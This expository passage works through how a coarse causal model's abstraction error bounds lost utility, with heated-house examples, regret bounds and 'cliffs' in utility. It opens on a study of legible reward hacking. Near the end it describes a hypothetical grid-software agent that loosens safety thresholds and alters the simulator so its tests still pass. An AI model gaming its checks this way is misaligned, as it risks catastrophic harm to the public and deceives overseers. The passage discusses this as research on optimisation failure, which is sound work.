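Biddulph and Carroll (2026) also made some progress on Wentworth's demand for a way to check. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, they raised a model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. The rewritten instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages removed much of the unwanted behaviour while keeping legitimate gains. People can therefore read the exploits that the optimiser has found, but the method can't show that there are no others, and an exploit that is hard to put into words might not appear.

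Learned distances are also hard to check against human judgements because researchers often adjust a model's internal distances to fit those judgements before comparing models. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the best-fitting model isn't always the right one. Two distances could agree on every pair of states that people have been asked about and still disagree on other pairs.

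### How much of the circularity remains

Learning a distance from people still relies on knowledge of what they value, because their values shape their answers. When the owner of the house says that 1 °C is more like 10 °C than like 0 °C, she is using her dislike of floods. But she doesn't have to put a number on that dislike, and people often find it easier to judge which of two states is closer to a third than to assign a utility.

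Her answer also relies on a fact about water, which a plumber could supply without knowing her preferences. A geneticist can likewise say that one changed letter of DNA will shorten a life and another will have no effect. Such knowledge can improve a distance without circularity, and it provides most of what the distance needs in the cases of DNA and frozen pipes. The rest is a judgement that lifespans and floods matter and the arrangement of the air does not, and almost everyone agrees on that.

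That agreement defines a class of utilities, so the class-based distance d_F applies if the true utility is in the class. One pair of states is enough to refute this assumption, if the distance puts them close together and people later find that one is far worse. Checking more pairs cannot prove the assumption, because the next pair may involve something nobody has considered. Adding utilities to the class to guard against this brings the same trade-off that the owner faced with her tenant's orchids. The guarantee covers more possible values, but more of the model's ordinary errors count as large.

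## How a coarse model's error becomes lost utility

Someone who has chosen a distance and has some idea of K can work out how much utility she might lose by using an inaccurate model. To do this, she needs the model's abstraction error α, the measure of inaccuracy that Beckers and colleagues use to define approximate causal abstraction.

### Two routes to a prediction

Suppose the detailed model of the heated house gives the temperature at every point in every room, and the coarse model gives only the average, T. We then fix one detailed intervention, such as running each radiator at a particular power, and one set of background conditions, such as the wind and temperature outside each wall.

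If we run the detailed model and then apply the abstraction map τ, we get an average of, say, 9.6 °C. If we simplify first, the radiator powers become "two kilowatts of heating" and the conditions outside become "a cold, windy night". From these two facts alone, the coarse model predicts 10 °C.

The two routes end 0.4 degrees apart. The abstraction error is the largest such gap over all allowed interventions i and all background conditions b:

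α = max d(τ(detailed outcome of i in b), coarse outcome of i′ in b′),

where i′ and b′ are the coarse versions of i and b. If there are several ways to translate the background conditions, Beckers and colleagues use the one that makes α smallest. When α is zero, the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. Other definitions of causal abstraction exist, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report no consensus on which of them suits which situation.

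The size of α also depends on the distance d that the user chooses. In the example from Beckers and colleagues of data on gender and height, a state has five variables in all, and the distance between states x and y is

√(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + w₅(x₅ − y₅)²),

where each weight w reflects how much the researcher cares about that variable. Suppose a model is wrong by 3 in the third variable and by 4 in the fourth. With both weights at 1, its error is 5. A researcher who sets w₃ to zero gets an error of 4, and one who sets w₄ to zero gets 3. Setting a weight to zero is safe only if utility doesn't depend on that variable.

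### From α to regret

Let u be the utility of a detailed state and U a utility function for coarse states. Suppose that U has Lipschitz constant K, and that within every cell u stays within η of the value that U gives to that cell. An action really leads to the detailed state x, but the coarse model predicts the coarse state c. Then

|u(x) − U(c)| ≤ |u(x) − U(τ(x))| + |U(τ(x)) − U(c)| ≤ η + Kα.

The first term is the loss of accuracy from describing the real outcome coarsely, and the second comes from predicting the wrong coarse outcome. The model therefore misjudges the utility of each action by at most η + Kα. Choosing the action with the highest predicted utility is like optimising a proxy with that error, so by the same argument as before,

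regret ≤ 2(η + Kα).

Suppose the owner considers only settings that keep the house between 5 and 30 °C, where K = 2 and the pipes are safe. Her model is wrong by at most half a degree, and the heating is even, so α = 0.5 and η = 0. The error in utility is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 for each setting, and her regret is at most 2. She can lose the full 2 units if the model predicts 10 °C for two settings but one gives 9.5 °C and the other 10.5 °C, because she may pick the warmer one and pay 2 units more for heating. No finite K works near freezing, so this guarantee doesn't apply there.

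If the heating is uneven, η is no longer zero. Suppose that, for a given average temperature, the way heat is spread across the rooms can raise or lower utility by up to 3 units. Then the bound on the error rises to 4 and the bound on regret rises to 8.

The derivation never uses a distance between detailed states, so utility can change abruptly between similar physical states, provided that it is smooth at the coarse level and nearly constant within each cell. The second condition fails for the two fertilized eggs, one with the progeria mutation, if a doctor's coarse description leaves out the DNA. Both eggs then lie in the same cell, although one leads to a life of 80 years and the other to one of 15. If utility counts only years of life, the best single value for that cell is 47.5 years, so η is at least 32.5 years, however accurate the model is in other ways.

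If the description records the mutation, the eggs lie in different cells and η can be small. The doctor can set the distance between those cells at 65, which gives K = 1 year per unit for this pair. If α is below 65, the model never predicts one kind of egg in place of the other. Utility still changes sharply between the two kinds, but the change now falls between cells, where a good model can track it. Grouping states by utility, as Kinney and Watson proposed for causes and effects, can also keep η small.

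A small α is of little use unless η is also small. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, imagine a laboratory that wants a simpler version of its model of smoking and lung cancer. A version that links smoking to a health index has an error of about 0.385 by their measure of consistency. A trivial model with only one possible state has an error of zero because it can never predict the wrong state, but it carries no information. If the owner of the house used such a model, it would put all temperatures from 5 to 30 °C in one cell. Utilities within that cell range from −60 to −10, so η would be 25 and the regret bound would be 50, the entire range of utilities.

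Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas therefore also measure information loss. For one of their measures, they translate a detailed intervention into coarse terms, run the coarse model, translate the result back into detailed terms, and compare it with the detailed model's result. The one-state model scores badly on this measure. But information loss differs from η because it also counts details nobody cares about, such as the arrangement of the air.

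### Errors that enter below the coarse level

So far, the error has been a distance between coarse states. But people often build a coarse model from a detailed one that is already inaccurate. To derive the ideal gas law, for example, a physicist can first make an approximation, by treating particle collisions as frictionless, and then an abstraction, by replacing the particles' individual energies with a temperature.

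The order of the two steps matters. If someone starts with an exact abstraction and then replaces it with a coarse model that is always within α of it, the final error is at most α. This is Proposition 5.1 in the paper by Beckers and colleagues. Proposition 5.2 covers the opposite order. Suppose a detailed simulation is always within α of the real system, measured by a distance d_L between detailed states, and the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the simulation. Its error relative to the real system is then at most kα, where

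k = max d_H(τ(x), τ(x′)) / d_L(x, x′).

Here x is the real outcome of an intervention, x′ is the simulated outcome under the same conditions, and d_H is the distance between coarse states. The factor k is needed because the two distances may be unrelated. The error in utility is now at most η + K·k·α, so smoothness at the detailed level matters here.

For an average temperature, k is at most 1, because the average can't be off by more than d_L, the largest temperature error at any point in the house. Lifespan is much more sensitive to errors in DNA. If a simulation gets only one letter wrong, and that error causes progeria, then α is one letter, k is 65 years per letter, and the coarse model's prediction is wrong by 65 years.

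The maximum in k covers only pairs of outcomes that the real system and the simulation produce. A simulation that misplaces every air molecule but gets every DNA letter right may have a k close to zero for predictions of lifespan. So even if utility changes very steeply in some physical directions, the bound can be useful when the errors lie in others. But using it this way requires knowing that the errors lie in those other directions, which a limit on the total physical error does not establish.

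Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, reach a similar conclusion. They want the error of several successive simplifications to be no greater than the sum of the errors at each step. Wasserstein distance has this property only if the maps between levels are "short", meaning they never increase a distance. In their smallest counterexample, a map leaves two outcomes as they are, but the distance between them is 1 at one level and 2 at the next, so the error doubles, which corresponds to k = 2.

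The same error can sometimes be attributed to either the coarse model or the detailed one. Beckers and colleagues prove that if each coarse variable summarizes its own separate group of detailed variables, one can always change the detailed model's equations so that the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the result. One can then attribute the whole error to the detailed equations. But the altered equations may not be close to the true ones, so this doesn't make kα small.

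### Bounds for uncertain outcomes

Many models predict probabilities instead of a single outcome. Suppose the real distribution of coarse outcomes after an action is P and the model predicts Q. One can turn Q into P by moving probability from some outcomes to others. Moving a share m of the probability over a distance d changes expected utility by at most K·m·d. With the cheapest set of moves, the total is

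|E_P(U) − E_Q(U)| ≤ K·W₁(P, Q),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. By a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which Asadi and colleagues use in their proofs, no better bound holds for every utility with constant K.

Beckers and colleagues instead define a probabilistic model's error by averaging the distance between the two routes over all background conditions, then taking the worst intervention. This pairs each real outcome with the prediction for the same conditions, which is one way of moving the probability but not always the one with the shortest average distance. Their error is therefore at least W₁, and K times their error is also a valid bound, but it can be much larger than the actual error in expected utility. Suppose a house is at 8 °C on half of all nights and 12 °C on the other half, and a model always predicts the wrong one of the two temperatures. The model is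 off by 4 degrees every night, but W₁ is zero and the model gets expected utility exactly right.

Knowing the probabilities can also reduce η. Suppose heating the house to an average of 10 °C leaves a corner frozen one time in a thousand, losing 100 units of utility. In the worst case, the coarse description omits a loss of 100 units. If the owner knows this probability, only the average loss of 0.1 units matters for expected utility.

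For someone more worried about serious mistakes than small ones, Beckers and colleagues also define an error as the probability p that the two routes end at least β apart. If utilities span a range of R, the error in expected utility is at most

Kβ + pR,

since smaller gaps cost less than Kβ and larger ones can't cost more than R. With K = 2, β = 0.5, p = 1% and R = 50, this is 1.5 units.

Other bounds need no K at all, only a finite range R. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome. Subtracting the midpoint of the range from every utility leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged, and no utility is then larger in size than R/2. Therefore

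|E_P(U) − E_Q(U)| ≤ (R/2)·Σ|P − Q| = R·TV(P, Q).

The Jensen–Shannon distance, JS, is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To define the divergence, suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw an outcome from P or from Q. The divergence is the amount of information that the outcome gives about the result of the flip. If we measure information with natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality implies that TV is at most √2·JS, so the error in expected utility is at most √2·R·JS.

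The next table gives these bounds for two faulty forecasts of the house's temperature, with K = 2 and R = 50. In the first, the house is equally likely to be at 18 or 22 °C, but the forecast gives 18.1 or 22.1 °C. In the second, the house will certainly be at 20 °C, but the forecast includes a 1% chance of 10 °C. The true error in expected utility is 0.2 in both cases.

| Bound based on | Every value 0.1 degrees too high | A false 1% chance of 10 °C |
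|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total variation | 50 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 50 | 4.2 |

In the first case, the two distributions don't overlap, so total variation has its maximum value of 1 and the bound is the entire range, whether the forecast is wrong by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite in this case.

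The total-variation bound of 0.5 in the second column would hold for any utility with a range of 50, even one that drops abruptly between 10 and 20 °C. This bound is therefore the better choice for someone who knows that her model rarely errs but doesn't know whether her values are smooth.

Rischel and Weichwald prefer the Jensen–Shannon distance because, when someone simplifies a model in stages, the combined error is at most the sum of the errors at each stage. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. One simplification drops the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further one drops the influence of the first. When both machines are at their highest setting, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for both together. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.20 for the first step, 0.22 for the second,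 and 0.37 for both together.

Even a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.37 can lead to a large error in expected utility. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature is above the lowest point on its scale, while the twice-simplified model gives almost no chance. If such a temperature lowered utility by 100 units, the simplified model's expected utility would be off by nearly 39 units, which is within the bound of 52.

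Rischel and Weichwald also object to choosing a distance between outcomes. They argue that this requires deciding how important the coarse variables are before knowing whether they are any good, and that people who know what they will use a model for can judge it directly by the actions it recommends. The second point is fair when somebody can test those actions safely. A bound is most useful when nobody can, for example because a bad action would be irreversible. Avoiding the choice of a distance between outcomes also has a drawback. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which does not require one, treats a forecast that is off by a tenth of a degree as completely wrong.

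### An exact model can recommend a worse action

*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) applies causal abstraction to decisions. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. In the paper's version, each action is an intervention in a causal model, and the agent has both a detailed and a coarse version of the problem. An online retailer might have two such models if two departments collected different data about the same advertisements.

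They measure two errors. The first, e, is the largest Wasserstein distance (in a version based on squared distances) between the reward distributions that the two routes give. The second, s, is how far the abstraction map itself shifts the rewards, for instance by rounding them. The averages of two distributions never differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between them. By the triangle inequality, the expected reward of an action in the detailed model therefore differs from that of its coarse counterpart by at most e + s. This bound has the same form as η + Kα, with s corresponding to η and e to Kα, where K = 1 because the outcome is itself the reward.

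One might expect the best detailed action to remain the best in the coarse model when e = 0. Zennaro and colleagues prove by counterexample that it need not:

| Action | Chance of 1.0 | Chance of 1.1 | Chance of 1.2 | Expected reward | Expected reward in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| Second | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The coarse model merges rewards of 1.0 and 1.1 into one outcome worth 0, and counts a reward of 1.2 as 1. It predicts the probability of each coarse outcome perfectly, so e = 0. But the first action is better in the detailed model and the second is better in the coarse one. An agent that uses the detailed problem's best action in the coarse problem loses 0.05 every time.

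The odd values of 0 and 1 are only part of the trouble. If we give the merged outcome a more sensible value of 1.05 and leave the other at 1.2, the first action has an expected value of 1.11 in the coarse model and the second has 1.1175. The second still scores higher because merging hides the fact that the first more often yields 1.1 instead of 1.0. But utility in the merged cell is now within 0.05 of its coarse value, so η = 0.05, α = 0, and regret in the detailed problem is at most 0.1, with an actual value of 0.015.

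In another of their examples, one treatment succeeds 62% of the time and the other 38%. If the abstraction map swaps the names of the treatments and also swaps "success" and "failure", every prediction remains consistent, but the better treatment now corresponds to the worse one. Zennaro and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it can't happen if the map has to preserve the order of the outcomes, as the example in the table does.

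Such reversals can't happen if e + s is less than half the gap in utility between the best action and the second best. At worst, the best action's estimated utility falls by less than half the gap and the second best's rises by less than half, so their order stays the same. The same reasoning works for η + Kα. Suppose the owner's thermostat has settings two degrees apart, and neighbouring settings differ by 4 units of utility. Her model misjudges each setting by at most 1, which is less than half of 4, so it always picks the right one and her regret is zero. In the table, the gap is only 0.015, so even a tiny error could reverse the order.

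When the gap is too small or unknown, the bound can still rule out some actions. One of their algorithms transfers the estimated rewards, each with a margin of error, discards any action whose upper limit is no higher than another's lower limit, and tests the rest. If the owner's model rates three settings at −20, −21 and −30, each with a margin of 1, she can rule out the last and try the other two. In a simulation based on advertising data from Adobe, their algorithms had less regret than one that started from scratch. But in a smaller test, where the possible rewards were 0.4, 0.5 and 10, transferring the estimates did worse than starting from scratch. The method also assumes that the agent knows the size of the abstraction error.

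### Errors over many steps

A plan usually involves more than one prediction. To forecast the temperature tomorrow evening, the owner might use a model that predicts one hour ahead, and feed each result back in as the starting point for the next hour. Asadi and colleagues work out how quickly the errors build up. Suppose each one-step prediction is within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the truth, and let L again be the Lipschitz constant of one step. By the nth step, the earlier error has grown by at most a factor of L and a new error of at most Δ has joined it:

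error(n) ≤ L·error(n − 1) + Δ.

Starting from a correctly measured state, this gives

error(n) ≤ Δ·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

In an unheated house, temperature differences shrink over time. If a tenth of any difference disappears each hour, L = 0.9. In the early stages of an epidemic, differences grow. If each case leads to 1.2 new ones in the next period, L = 1.2. With Δ = 0.5 in both cases, the bounds are:

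| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 93.3 |

With L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 5, however far ahead the model looks. With L = 1.2, it can grow without limit. If K = 2, the possible error in utility at the twentieth step is about 9 in the first case and 187 in the second. Asadi and colleagues show that the bound is tight when the model is deterministic and linear, so errors this large can occur in that case.

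The bound holds if L is the constant of either the real system or the model, so we can use the smaller one. A smooth model can therefore give reliable long-range forecasts of a system that is steep in some places, as long as each one-step prediction is within Δ everywhere. That condition allows little steepness. For example, if the model has L = 0.9 and Δ is 0.5, the real system can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.2 only if that distance is at most about 3.3, because stretching a larger distance by that much would break the one-step guarantee.

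For a total over all future steps, with the reward's constant K_R and the discount factor γ as before and no further choices along the way, the error in the value of a state is at most

γ·K_R·Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)), provided that γL < 1.

With γ = 0.9, K_R = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the bound is about 47 when L = 0.9. For comparison, keeping the house at 10 °C forever has a discounted cost of 200. When L = 1.2, there is again no bound.

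The owner can avoid most of this by reading the thermometer every hour and starting again from the true temperature, which removes the accumulated error. This works for a house because she can see and correct mistakes before they do harm. It wouldn't help somebody who had to commit to a whole plan in advance.

### Finding out how large the error is

All these bounds take α or Δ as given, but in practice someone has to measure it. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty ways of judging whether a coarse model is valid. They used ten simulated systems with a known correct coarse model, including a gas, a predator-prey population and the MOS 6502 computer chip. They also made broken versions of the coarse models to see which measures would detect the errors.

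Measures that only compare a model's output with ordinary data often missed the faults, because a wrong model can match all the data collected without interventions. The most reliable measure was the paper's own Causal Abstraction Error, which averages the gap between the two routes over randomly chosen interventions. It also changes the detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they make no difference. Only versions of this measure detected the faults in all six controlled tests, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems.

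A model's average error is much easier to estimate than its maximum error, but it gives a weaker guarantee. A model with an average error of 0.5 over 1,000 actions could have no error on 999 of them and an error of 500 on the last. If the model greatly overrates that action, someone who trusts the model will choose it. This is extremal Goodhart again, and it is why the bound on regret has to use the maximum error.

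Rare errors also take many interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this with a small program that ranks a list of numbers, and a false account of it that fails only when the first number is the smallest. For a list of ℓ numbers, this happens one time in ℓ, and detecting the fault with 95% reliability takes about 2.5ℓ interventions. At that rate, an error that affects one input in 10,000 would take about 25,000 interventions to find. In general, the number of interventions needed is proportional to 1/p for an error on a fraction p of inputs, and it doesn't depend on how complicated the detailed system is.

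Even a perfect score on such a test doesn't guarantee that η is small, because the test checks whether the omitted variables affect the coarse outcome, not whether they affect utility. If the owner's boiler leaks carbon monoxide, her model may still predict the temperature T perfectly, since the gas doesn't affect T, even though it could seriously harm the people in the house.

A measured error may also be out of date by the time someone relies on it. A heating model that was accurate in mild winters may be poor in a harsh one, because the distribution of background conditions has changed. To address this, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, learn the abstraction map that minimizes the worst-case error, averaged over interventions, among distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the one in their data.

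Their maps are linear, so a matrix T represents each one. (This T has nothing to do with temperature.) If z is the mismatch between the two routes in the original data for a given intervention, and r_L and r_H are the amounts by which conditions may shift at the detailed and coarse levels, the worst-case squared error is at most the average over interventions of

(z + r_H + r_L·‖T‖)².

‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a change in the detailed variables, so it plays the same role as k in Proposition 5.2. For a single intervention with z = 1 and both shifts equal to 0.5, the bound is 4 if ‖T‖ = 1 and about 42 if ‖T‖ = 10. A map that is very sensitive to some detail is therefore risky even if it fits the existing data well.

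In tests with heavily corrupted data, the benefit of the robust method ranged from slight to very large. On battery manufacturing data, its average error was 297, compared with 320 for a similar non-robust method, but both figures varied by about 150 or more between runs. On coloured images of handwritten digits, its error was 215, compared with about 22,200 for the non-robust method and 471 for the best competing method. In the linear simulations, however, the non-robust method did slightly better when conditions stayed the same.

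The guarantee covers only shifts up to the chosen size. Felekis and colleagues prove how large that size must be to account for a limited sample. The required size shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With six detailed variables, halving it takes about 64 times as much data. But their theorem assumes that the data come from the same conditions in which people will use the model. If the climate changes, the owner has to decide for herself how much colder a winter to prepare for.

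## Error bounds when utility is smooth only almost everywhere

The regret bound 2(η + Kα) doesn't cover a house near freezing, because utility drops abruptly there and no finite K works. But the house has only one such drop, and everywhere else its utility changes by just 2 units per degree. Treating the drop separately gives a bound that holds on average, although an agent that searches for the highest predicted utility can do far worse than that average.

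### Adding a cliff to the bound

Suppose that coarse utility is the sum of two parts. The first is Lipschitz with constant K. The second is 0 on one side of a boundary and −J on the other, where J > 0. For the house, the first part is −2T, the boundary is at 0 °C, and J = 100. Suppose also that the heating is even, so η = 0.

If the model's prediction and the real outcome are on the same side of the cliff, only the first part can differ, by at most Kα. If they straddle the cliff, the error can be as large as Kα + J. When they straddle it with probability p,

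expected error in utility ≤ (1 − p)·Kα + p·(Kα + J) = Kα + pJ.

With several cliffs, each adds its own probability times its own height.

For example, suppose that the owner's predictions fall evenly between 0 and 20 °C and are never wrong by more than 0.5 °C. The actual temperature can be on the other side of freezing only if the prediction is within 0.5 °C of freezing, which is true of 0.5/20 = 2.5% of predictions. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 + 0.025 × 100 = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 units. If the error is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5 °C, the actual temperature is below freezing for only a quarter of those predictions, so p is about 0.6%.

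This p resembles the measure of serious errors that Beckers and colleagues define, the probability that prediction and reality are at least β apart. But a large error need not cross a cliff, and a small one may. A model that is often wrong by five degrees is harmless if the house is always above 15 °C, whereas an error of 0.2 °C can burst the pipes of a house at 0.1 °C. The two probabilities are related as follows:

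p ≤ Pr(error of at least β) + Pr(prediction within β of the cliff).

This holds because if the predicted and actual temperatures are on opposite sides of the cliff and differ by less than β, the prediction must be within β of the cliff. If 1% of errors are 0.1 °C or more, and predictions again fall evenly between 0 and 20 °C, then p is at most 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%. Beckers and colleagues take the worst case over all allowed interventions, so their measure limits the first term whatever the owner does, but the second term depends entirely on which actions she chooses.

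### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an outcome depends on many bits. Suppose there are 10,001 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is worth either 100 units or nothing. Under a critical-bit rule, the first bit alone decides the outcome. Under majority rule, the more common value decides. Under a parity rule, the outcome depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd.

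If distance is the number of bits that differ, all three rules have K = 100, because flipping one bit can change the outcome. The rules do differ in the influence of their bits. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) calls a bit pivotal for an input if flipping it would change the outcome, and defines the bit's influence as the fraction of inputs for which it is pivotal. A voter in a majority vote is pivotal only when the other n − 1 voters split evenly, which happens with probability about √(2/(πn)).

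| Rule | Influence of each bit | Average number of pivotal bits | Chance that 1% noise changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical bit | 100% for one bit, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0.5% |
| Majority | 0.8% | 80 | 4.5% |
| Parity | 100% | 10,001 | 50% |

The last column uses a kind of noise that *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) applies to such functions. Each bit has a 1% chance of getting a new random value, which may be the same as the old one, so about 50 bits change on average. The Lipschitz bound allows 50 changed bits to alter utility by up to 5,000 units. The average change in utility, pJ, is 0.5 units for the critical bit, 4.5 for the majority vote and 50 for parity.

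The critical-bit rule is thus the most robust of the three to random errors, but anyone who can choose which bit to flip can reverse the outcome with one change. Reversing a typical majority vote takes about 40 changes. The genome is somewhat like the critical-bit rule in that most single-letter changes do little, but a few, such as the progeria mutation, are devastating.

No rule of this kind is safe against targeted changes if both outcomes are reasonably likely. Garban and Steif present a theorem by Kahn, Kalai and Linial that some bit always has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial also proved a more worrying result, that when n is large, some small group of bits can always decide the outcome almost certainly, whatever the others are. The group's share of the bits can shrink almost as fast as 1/log n. For 10²² bits, 1/log n is about 2%, though the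 theorem doesn't give exact sizes.

Influence also depends on which inputs are common. If each of 10,001 voters independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, the probability that a particular vote is pivotal is below 10⁻⁹⁰. But a campaign that pays for every yes vote and wants to win as cheaply as possible will stop at 5,001. Losing any one of those votes would then change the result, so all 5,001 are pivotal.

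### Why optimisers go to the edge

An owner who wants to save on heating behaves like that campaign. Suppose her thermostat adjusts in steps of 0.1 °C. Under her model, the best setting is the lowest one above freezing, with a predicted temperature of 0.1 °C and a predicted utility of −0.2. If the predicted temperature is half a degree too high, the house is actually at −0.4 °C, the pipes burst, and utility is 0.8 − 100 = −99.2.

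The model is as accurate as before, but the error in utility is 99 units instead of an average of at most 3.5. That average included many predictions far from freezing, which an owner who always picks the best predicted setting never uses. If the temperature error is again equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 °C, her chance of burst pipes is 40%, about 64 times the 0.6% for evenly spread predictions.

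An optimiser moves dangerously close to a cliff when the predicted utility keeps rising right up to the edge, as it often does when a safety reserve costs money. If the owner's utility is instead highest with the house at 20 °C, the best setting is far from freezing and p is zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes the tests. The grid now has fewer small outages but runs much closer to a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably be harmless, because it would struggle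 to get any software change accepted.

An optimiser can also change how an action is carried out. In the earlier example of a house heated to an average of 10 °C, a corner freezes one time in a thousand, and the average loss is only 0.1 units. If the cheapest way of heating the house is the one that freezes the corner, an agent that minimises cost will choose it every time and lose 100 units each time. A value of p measured under ordinary behaviour therefore doesn't carry over to an optimiser, even if the model, the house and the weather stay the same.

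### Cliffs in uncertain places

The optimiser has a harder time finding the edge if the edge isn't always in the same place. Suppose the temperature at which pipes burst is random, with a probability density of at most κ per degree. A prediction and an outcome α apart straddle the cliff only if it lies between them, so p is at most κα, and

expected error in utility ≤ (K + κJ)·α.

If the bursting point is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2 °C, then κ = 0.25, and an error of 0.5 °C gives a bound of (2 + 25) × 0.5 = 13.5 units. The bound holds for every setting, including the one an optimiser would choose, provided that neither the choice of setting nor the model's error depends on the bursting point. The bound weakens as κ grows. *Semi-bandit Optimization in the Dispersed Setting* (2019) notes that in the limit of infinite κ, an adversary can choose the exact position of the discontinuity.

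Uncertainty about where the jumps fall makes a large difference to an agent that learns from experience. *Online Optimization of Smoothed Piecewise Constant Functions* (Cohen-Addad and Kanade, 2016) studies a learner that repeatedly picks a number between 0 and 1 and faces a new function with jumps each time. If an adversary places the jumps exactly, any learner's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round never shrinks towards zero. If the positions of the jumps are somewhat uncertain, some algorithms have average regret that does shrink towards zero.

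Dispersion is a related condition that makes "smooth almost everywhere" precise for a collection of functions. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (2017) defines functions that are Lipschitz between their jumps as (w, k)-dispersed if no ball of radius w contains jumps from more than k of them. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 houses whose pipes burst at temperatures spread evenly between −5 and 5 °C. Any interval 0.2 degrees wide contains about 20 of these temperatures, so the houses' utility functions are roughly (0.1, 20)-dispersed. If the landlord keeps all the houses at the same temperature and it drops by 0.1 °C, the pipes burst in about ten of them. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves that dispersion is likely even when an adversary reacts to everything that has happened so far, as long as each jump's position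 keeps some randomness.

These results are more reassuring for someone who makes many small decisions than for someone who makes a single large one. The learner finds the jumps partly by suffering losses, so it has to be able to survive them. In practice, the jumps may also be in the same place for everyone. If all 1,000 houses have ordinary pipes that burst just below 0 °C, one cold night can damage them all.

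### Margins and extra variables

The simplest way to handle a known cliff in utility is to stay away from it. If the model is never wrong by more than 0.5 °C, the owner can rule out every setting with a predicted temperature of 0.5 °C or less. The pipes then can't freeze, and the extra heating lowers her utility by about 1 unit.

When errors have no firm limit, she has to balance the cost of the margin against the remaining risk. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the best margin is about 1.4 °C, and the pipes still freeze about 0.3% of the time. If burst pipes cost 10,000 units instead of 100, the best margin rises only to about 2 °C, because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. If extreme errors were more common, the margin would have to be much wider.

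Another option is for the coarse description to record whether the pipes are frozen, as well as the average temperature. Adding 50 to the distance between frozen and unfrozen houses again gives K = 2 everywhere. But a wrong prediction about the pipes now adds 50 to the abstraction error. If this happens with probability p, it adds 2 × 50 × p = 100p to the expected error in utility, which is the same pJ as before.

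The new variable helps only if the owner can predict it more accurately than the average temperature allows. A sensor on the coldest pipe might let her predict that pipe's temperature to within 0.05 °C. If the predictions for the pipe again fall evenly between 0 and 20 °C, p is at most 0.25%, and the bound falls from 3.5 units to 1.25. The sensor would also reveal a frozen pipe in an otherwise warm house. This approach requires extra equipment and a more complicated model, and both requirements grow with the number of cliffs.

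Neither remedy works for a cliff that nobody has identified. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually correct a goal once they notice a way it can fail, but that there may be too many such failures to list in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed goal must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes a list would need before one of them proved achievable.

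Suppose values run up to 1, results below 0.5 count as catastrophic, and optimising an arbitrary goal typically achieves about 0.001. If even the most achievable outcome is possible only one time in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount of data actually needed to be far larger, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

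Their first theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which rules out smoothness. A second version allows known groups of equally good outcomes, but the groups are still independent. If human utility is smooth over most of the space, a designer can learn much more from each example than either theorem allows, but that smoothness doesn't reveal where utility changes abruptly.

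### Preparing for changed conditions

The robust method of Felekis and colleagues protects against a shift in background conditions. Near a cliff, even a small shift can matter a great deal. Suppose houses are spread evenly between 0 and 20 °C, and conditions may change their temperatures by an average of 0.1 °C in the most harmful way possible. The coldest tenth of the houses are on average one degree above freezing. Cooling only these houses, each just enough to freeze it, lowers the overall average by 0.1 °C. A model that doesn't account for this change is wrong about 10% of the houses, so pJ is 10 units.

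Someone who knows where the cliff is can calculate this figure and prepare for it. If she didn't know, she would have to assume it might be right next to the most common temperature, where an even smaller shift would be enough.

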